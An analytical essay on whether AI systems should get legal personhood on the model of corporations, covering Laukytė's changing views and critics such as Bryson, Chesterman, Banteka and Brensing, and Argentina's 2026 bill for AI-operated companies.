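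A better reason for not suing a watermill is that it has an owner and no property of its own. American lawyers already think about software in this way. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the law that Bayern quotes, describes computer programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them. When a program malfunctions, even in a way nobody anticipated, the user faces the same legal consequences as with any other tool. Personless has property and no owner, so it makes sense to sue it, however mechanical it is.

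Mocanu objects to the word "intelligent" in "intelligent machine". She writes that we have no definition of intelligence and only a limited ability to detect it in others, so the new metaphor does little to settle the legal status of AI. She concedes that the law uses similarly vague words anyway, and that they become the most disputed points in hard cases. The criticism is sound, but Dan-Cohen's argument does not need the adjective, because it depends on whether anyone's autonomy is at stake.

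Mocanu's own proposal begins with partial legal capacity (*Teilrechtsfähigkeit*), an idea from German civil law that she thinks could work for AI if we understood legal personhood as a bundle. She then adapts the bundle view into a "gradient theory", in which legal personhood is a matter of degree.

### What changed after 2017

A machine that can own a warehouse and sue a supplier is still a legal person in the usual sense, because it holds rights and duties of its own. Pollman writes that corporate personhood "stands for little more than the mere recognition that corporations can hold rights". If so, Laukytė has not taken AI out of the category by renaming it. But she has changed the argument for giving AI a particular right, because it is no longer enough to say that persons have the right and that AI is a person.

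She has also changed her view of what rights should be fitted to. Her enabling rights of 2017 were based on an agent's capacities. In *The intelligent machine* she distinguishes between fitting rights to the holder's abilities, so that it can reach its full potential, and fitting them to the purposes it is meant to serve. She now regards robots more as means than as ends in themselves, which favours fitting their rights to their purposes.

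A hospital's diagnostic system would need access to patients' records whether rights follow abilities or purposes. But suppose it also turned out to be good at designing clinical trials. If rights follow abilities, it has at least the start of a case for being allowed to design them, but if rights follow purposes, it has a case only if the hospital or society wants a trial designer. The purposes a robot is meant to serve are presumably ones that people have given it, so basing rights on purposes brings Laukytė much closer to List and Pettit, whose test of human benefit she had called anthropocentric.

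She has also reversed her attitude to the history of corporate rights. In 2017 she thought that artificial agents might follow corporations from narrow rights to wider ones, provided there were good reasons at each stage. She now wants to avoid that widening. She still thinks that corporations and AI should be considered together, and that the law should fit rights to the particular holder.

Laukytė calls the argument a work in progress and says she may revise her view that robots are means as they evolve. UPF still lists personhood among her interests. If she did come to see some robots as ends in themselves, Dan-Cohen's distinction suggests that those robots could claim rights based on their own autonomy, which he mostly denies to corporations. The same metaphor would then no longer suit both robots and corporations.

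## Objections to modelling AI on the corporation, 2017 to 2026

Most writers who reject the comparison between AI and corporations do not mention Laukytė. Their objections still apply to her work, but often to only one of her two positions, because by 2021 she had abandoned part of the view they criticize.

### Two authors who cite her

Militsyna (2022), in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the Vilnius law journal *Teisė*, lists Laukytė's 2021 argument against the word "person" among the objections to AI personhood. She nonetheless thinks companies are a better comparison for AI than human beings are, and proposes a "truncated" legal personhood that covers only some civil-law relations. A machine might sell goods but could not marry, and criminal law would not apply to it. The extent of its personhood would depend on its capabilities, its functions and the goals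 people set for it.

This partly answers the 2021 argument, since less depends on the word "person" if a legislature lists a machine's rights. Laukytė could reply that corporations also began with short lists. The 2017 argument is unaffected, and Militsyna's proposal even resembles enabling rights. But under the proposal, the owner of a dangerous system would have to register it, insure it and pay into a reserve fund for losses the insurance did not cover. If she sold the system, the buyer would get the fund too. A victim would therefore be paid from the owner's insurance or reserve fund, and it is hard to see what the machine's personhood adds.

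Militsyna considers a claim by the criminal lawyers Monika Simmler and Nora Markwalder that legal personhood for robots may follow from social recognition but cannot create it. She asks in reply whether companies had such recognition before they became legal persons. Simmler and Markwalder's claim challenges Laukytė's 2017 view that a person is whatever can take part in a system of obligations, because a machine's own abilities are not enough if other people must first accept it as a participant.

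Baeyaert's *Beyond Personhood* (*Technology and Regulation*, 2025) engages with Laukytė much less. It cites her 2019 conference paper in footnotes on what AI can do and what autonomy means, but does not treat it as a position that needs an answer. Baeyaert objects to the corporate model in general terms, arguing that shareholders, directors and officers control a corporation and can answer for it, while a learning system may do things its developers never foresaw. Baeyaert would allow limited recognition of AI in some settings, provided that humans keep ultimate liability.

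### Who stands behind the machine

The experts who signed the 2018 open letter against electronic persons had already made this objection. They argued that a robot's status could not be modelled on that of a legal entity such as a company, because a legal entity has human beings who represent and direct it, and a robot does not. The letter had 156 signatories from 14 countries, according to Novelli, Floridi and Sartor in *AI as Legal Persons*, though Agence Europe gave the number as 162.

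The objection conflates representing a company with directing it. Humans represent a company when, for example, they sign its contracts and hire its lawyers. The law can arrange this for almost anything. New Zealand, for instance, made the Whanganui River a legal person and gave it human guardians. Humans also direct a company, which includes noticing when a profitable plan is wrong, and a guardian who only signs papers does not do this.

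The letter's point is strongest against the 2017 argument, where Laukytė said that corporations get their moral judgment from their members and could only hope that machines would develop their own. It matters little to her later position, because she too opposes making AI a legal person, and her model for the corporation, Dan-Cohen's Personless, Inc., also has no people behind it. She and the signatories still disagree about corporations. The signatories thought that the people behind a company justify its status, whereas Laukytė thinks "person" was the wrong word even for companies made up of people.

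Chesterman (2026) writes in *From Slaves to Synths?* that a corporation's decisions can ultimately be traced to human agents and shareholders, while an AI system's actions may be opaque even to its makers. The Herald of Free Enterprise case suggests that this overstates how transparent companies are.

### Empty accounts and liability shields

In 2017 the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued against electronic persons, largely because a machine would be hard to hold to account. They accept that a legal system can make almost anything a legal person, but a machine's rights leave the people it deals with worse off if nobody can enforce its duties. Suppose a court orders an electronic person to pay an injured cyclist €200,000, and its account holds €3,000. A human who cannot pay may still have to apologise or go to prison, but neither would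 mean much to a machine. Requiring the maker to fund the account at the start helps only until the money runs out.

Bryson and her co-authors use the International Tin Council as a cautionary example. A group of states tried to control the world tin market through the Council, which borrowed money and could not pay its debts after the price of tin collapsed. In 1989 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found no rule that would let the creditors recover the money from the member states, because the creditors had made their contracts with the Council. Bryson and her co-authors expect manufacturers to use robots in the same way, giving them the activities most likely to end in a lawsuit. Courts could pierce the veil and hold the manufacturers liable, but they rarely do so.

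They also cite the US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, which places legal duties on the people who use a weapon and never on the weapon, however autonomous it is. Under that rule, legal responsibility for what Laukytė's military robot does to the child soldier does not depend on whether the robot understands its actions.

Laukytė's four conditions of 2017 do not require an agent to have assets, so an agent might understand its duties perfectly and still own nothing that a court could seize. Her 2021 position is at least as open to this objection. Under it, an intelligent machine can own property and make contracts, but if the machine has no assets, its creditors are no better off than those of an empty company.

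In May 2026, Bryson restated her view more broadly in *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*. She holds that nobody can build an artefact that is a human being's peer, and that if the law gave responsibility to anything a factory can make and quickly copy, the thing would become "just a vector of power for capital". Copying is a serious problem for the 2017 argument, because if one trading program qualified for enabling rights, ten thousand copies presumably would too, and whoever could afford the most computers would control the most rights-holders. People can already register many companies, but each one needs at least some paperwork. Bryson adds that "corporations are also not people", which is close to what Laukytė has argued since 2019.

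### What the public would get in return

An empty company can cheat its creditors even if human beings run it. The law tolerates this risk because, as Chesterman (2020) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, protecting investors from a company's debts is often the whole point of forming one. The usual justification is that this protection encourages people to invest and start businesses. The law also provides safeguards, such as the letters "Ltd" after a company's name, which warn creditors.

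Chesterman doubts that legal personality for AI would bring a comparable benefit. Trading algorithms already make binding agreements without it for the firms that use them. He thinks lawyers often overstate the accountability gaps, and that creating electronic persons to fill them would give firms a reason to shift risks onto machines. Punishing AI systems would not add much either. A fine deters a company because its managers care about money, but it would deter an AI system only if someone had programmed the system to maximise its gains. A regulator can also recall a dangerous product without a criminal conviction.

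Chesterman argued in 2026 that most legal systems could make AI a legal person, but that none has to and none should for now. He would reconsider if a system ever showed sustained consciousness, empathy and accountability. This part of his argument does not affect Laukytė's, because consciousness is not among her 2017 conditions and her later view does not depend on it. His demand for a public benefit does count against her 2017 argument, which shows at most that a machine could use a right. It has little force against her 2021 position, which already ties rights to the purposes they serve. Chesterman also allows that lawmakers could create corporate structures for AI systems, as long as any limit on liability is transparent and the ordinary rules for companies apply.

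His confidence in existing law seems somewhat less justified in Europe than it did in 2020. The European Commission later proposed a directive on AI liability, but withdrew it in 2025 after what Baeyaert describes as sustained industry resistance and limited political support. Novelli and his co-authors point out that the EU still has the AI Act and a reformed product liability law, which both treat AI as a product. Victims therefore have some protection, though less than Parliament wanted in 2020.

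### What American courts have looked for

If the law could make AI a legal person, a judge might do it before any legislature did. The legal scholar Nadia Banteka examined that possibility using US court decisions from 1809 onwards. She found 53 cases that discuss what makes an artificial entity a legal person, of which ten came from the Supreme Court, 22 from lower federal courts and 21 from state courts. She labelled every ground the judges gave, which produced 32 conditions, and counted how often each appeared.

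The most common condition for legal personhood was a statute conferring it, which came up in 47% of the cases. The ability to sue and be sued came up in 40%, a statute that judges could read as implying personhood in 15%, and likeness to a natural person in 6%. Autonomy, which features constantly in academic writing about AI, came up in a single case (2%), and intelligence and awareness were almost absent. Some courts, especially lower state courts, also relied on the entity being made up of individuals.

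Banteka concludes that this case law does not support personhood for AI, because no statute confers it and an AI system is not a group of people. She also finds much of the courts' reasoning circular, because the ability to sue normally results from being a legal person and so cannot explain why something is one.

This is persuasive as a forecast of what judges will do, and Novelli and colleagues also rely on it when they predict that courts are unlikely to act without legislation. Banteka also says that the findings should make legislators hesitate, which is harder to accept. The most common condition in her findings is that a legislature has decided the matter, so the cases offer little guidance on what a legislature should decide. Judges ruling on companies and associations would also naturally mention the people in them, without meaning that nothing else could ever qualify.

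The study undermines one premise of Laukytė's 2017 argument. She reasoned from the conditions under which group agents have rights, but American judges seem to have recognised artificial entities without asking whether they were rational or could tell right from wrong. She can answer that she was describing good reasons for granting rights, not how judges usually decide. The circularity Banteka found fits the 2021 argument rather well, because once judges treat a status and its rights as proof of each other, more rights can follow without anyone giving a reason.

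### The case for a limited status

Novelli and his co-authors explain how AI personhood could make sense, without campaigning for it. On the view they call singularist, anything that holds even one right or duty is a legal person. On the cluster view, a legal person holds a large bundle of legal positions, and the standard case is the adult human being. A legislature that took the cluster view could model AI on a child, who has protection from harm but cannot make contracts alone, or on a corporation, which can make contracts and sue but has fewer protections. Novelli and his co-authors suggest that a limited form of legal autonomy might suit low-risk systems, such as virtual assistants, better than high-risk ones.

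They also think that AI systems might need to fill social roles in practice for a long time before the law recognised them, as corporations did. This partly supports Laukytė's 2017 view that personhood is something an agent does. In one of their examples, EU data protection law gives companies no data protection rights of their own. This counts against her 2021 fear that a shared word brings shared rights, though she takes her main examples from the United States.

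Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, makes a more direct case for personhood. He argues that we cannot tell whether advanced AI systems are conscious or have interests. Treating a being that matters morally as an object could cause serious and irreversible harm, which he considers worse than the wasted money and paperwork of giving legal standing to something that does not matter morally. He therefore wants institutions in place before anyone settles the question, and proposes two companies. An AI system would act through an operating company with a defined purpose, and a holding company controlled by a natural person would keep formal liability, a veto and the authority to shut the system down. A pilot using EU limited companies is in development.

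Brensing thinks Bryson, Diamantis and Grant were right to fear liability shields, but says they had in mind a model in which the machine replaces the responsible human. His model keeps that human and lets victims sue a single company instead of chasing developers, operators and data suppliers. This is a fair reply, but a parent company does not normally pay its subsidiary's debts, so the two-company structure helps victims only if the holding company is actually liable and has money. Brensing also relies on courts to pierce the veil in cases of abuse, which they rarely do.

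The precautionary argument gives the proposal little support. If an AI system might have interests of its own, letting it run a company does little to protect them while a human can still switch it off. The structure makes more sense as a way to organise business and liability. In that role it suits Laukytė's 2021 position, because the operating company's rights can follow from its purpose without anyone deciding whether the AI is a person.

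### Argentina's "non-human corporations"

Argentina's government has now put the corporate model into a bill. *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that in May 2026 President Javier Milei sent the Senate a draft law creating a new category of company for businesses that AI operates. *Milei permitirá que "corporaciones no humanas" sean dirigidas por IA* (Jaureguy, 2026) reports that Milei promoted the idea in the Financial Times as part of a plan to attract AI companies with lower taxes and less regulation.

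In *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, Stanciuc (2026) found that the bill requires a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. This largely answers the objection that the companies' accounts might be empty, provided that the promoter has money and is liable for all the company's debts. Such a promoter would risk much more than a shareholder in an ordinary limited company.

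It is less clear whether this protection will last. El Mostrador's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) reports that in September Milei promised AI companies "limited liability" at the United Nations and to business audiences. He may have meant limited liability for investors only, with the promoter still fully liable, or he may want weaker safeguards than the bill contains.

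The historian Yuval Noah Harari warned against the plan, and Milei argued with him publicly in June (Gestión, *Milei entra en disputa por su defensa en otorgar personalidad jurídica*, 2026). Experts told the news agency EFE, in a report that ABC Color also carried, that the plan was a leap into the void that would make Argentina a "laboratory of artificial impunity". The plan was still a bill in late September.

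Some American states have legislated against AI personhood. A 2022 Idaho statute prohibits granting personhood to AI, and a 2024 Utah statute forbids government bodies to grant or recognise it. These statutes probably would not stop someone from forming a company like Bayern's, because the legal person would then be the company, not the AI.

How Laukytė's two positions apply to an Argentine company of this kind has to be inferred. Registering a company involves no test of the software that runs it, and under the 2017 argument, software that cannot make moral judgments would have no rights of its own. The company might still count as a group agent if its human representative supplied the missing judgment, but a representative who signs whatever the software decides would supply very little. If a later system could reason morally, that would be a reason to consider giving the system itself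 more rights.

On the 2021 view, the company is Personless with a few humans attached, and the software's moral abilities matter much less. The company could buy, sell and sue, because its purpose requires these powers. It should not be able to claim religious freedom or pay for election campaigns, and it would be safest for the statute to rule out both from the start. Laukytė, who wants robots to have social purposes, would probably also object to Milei's main aim in creating it, which is to attract investment.
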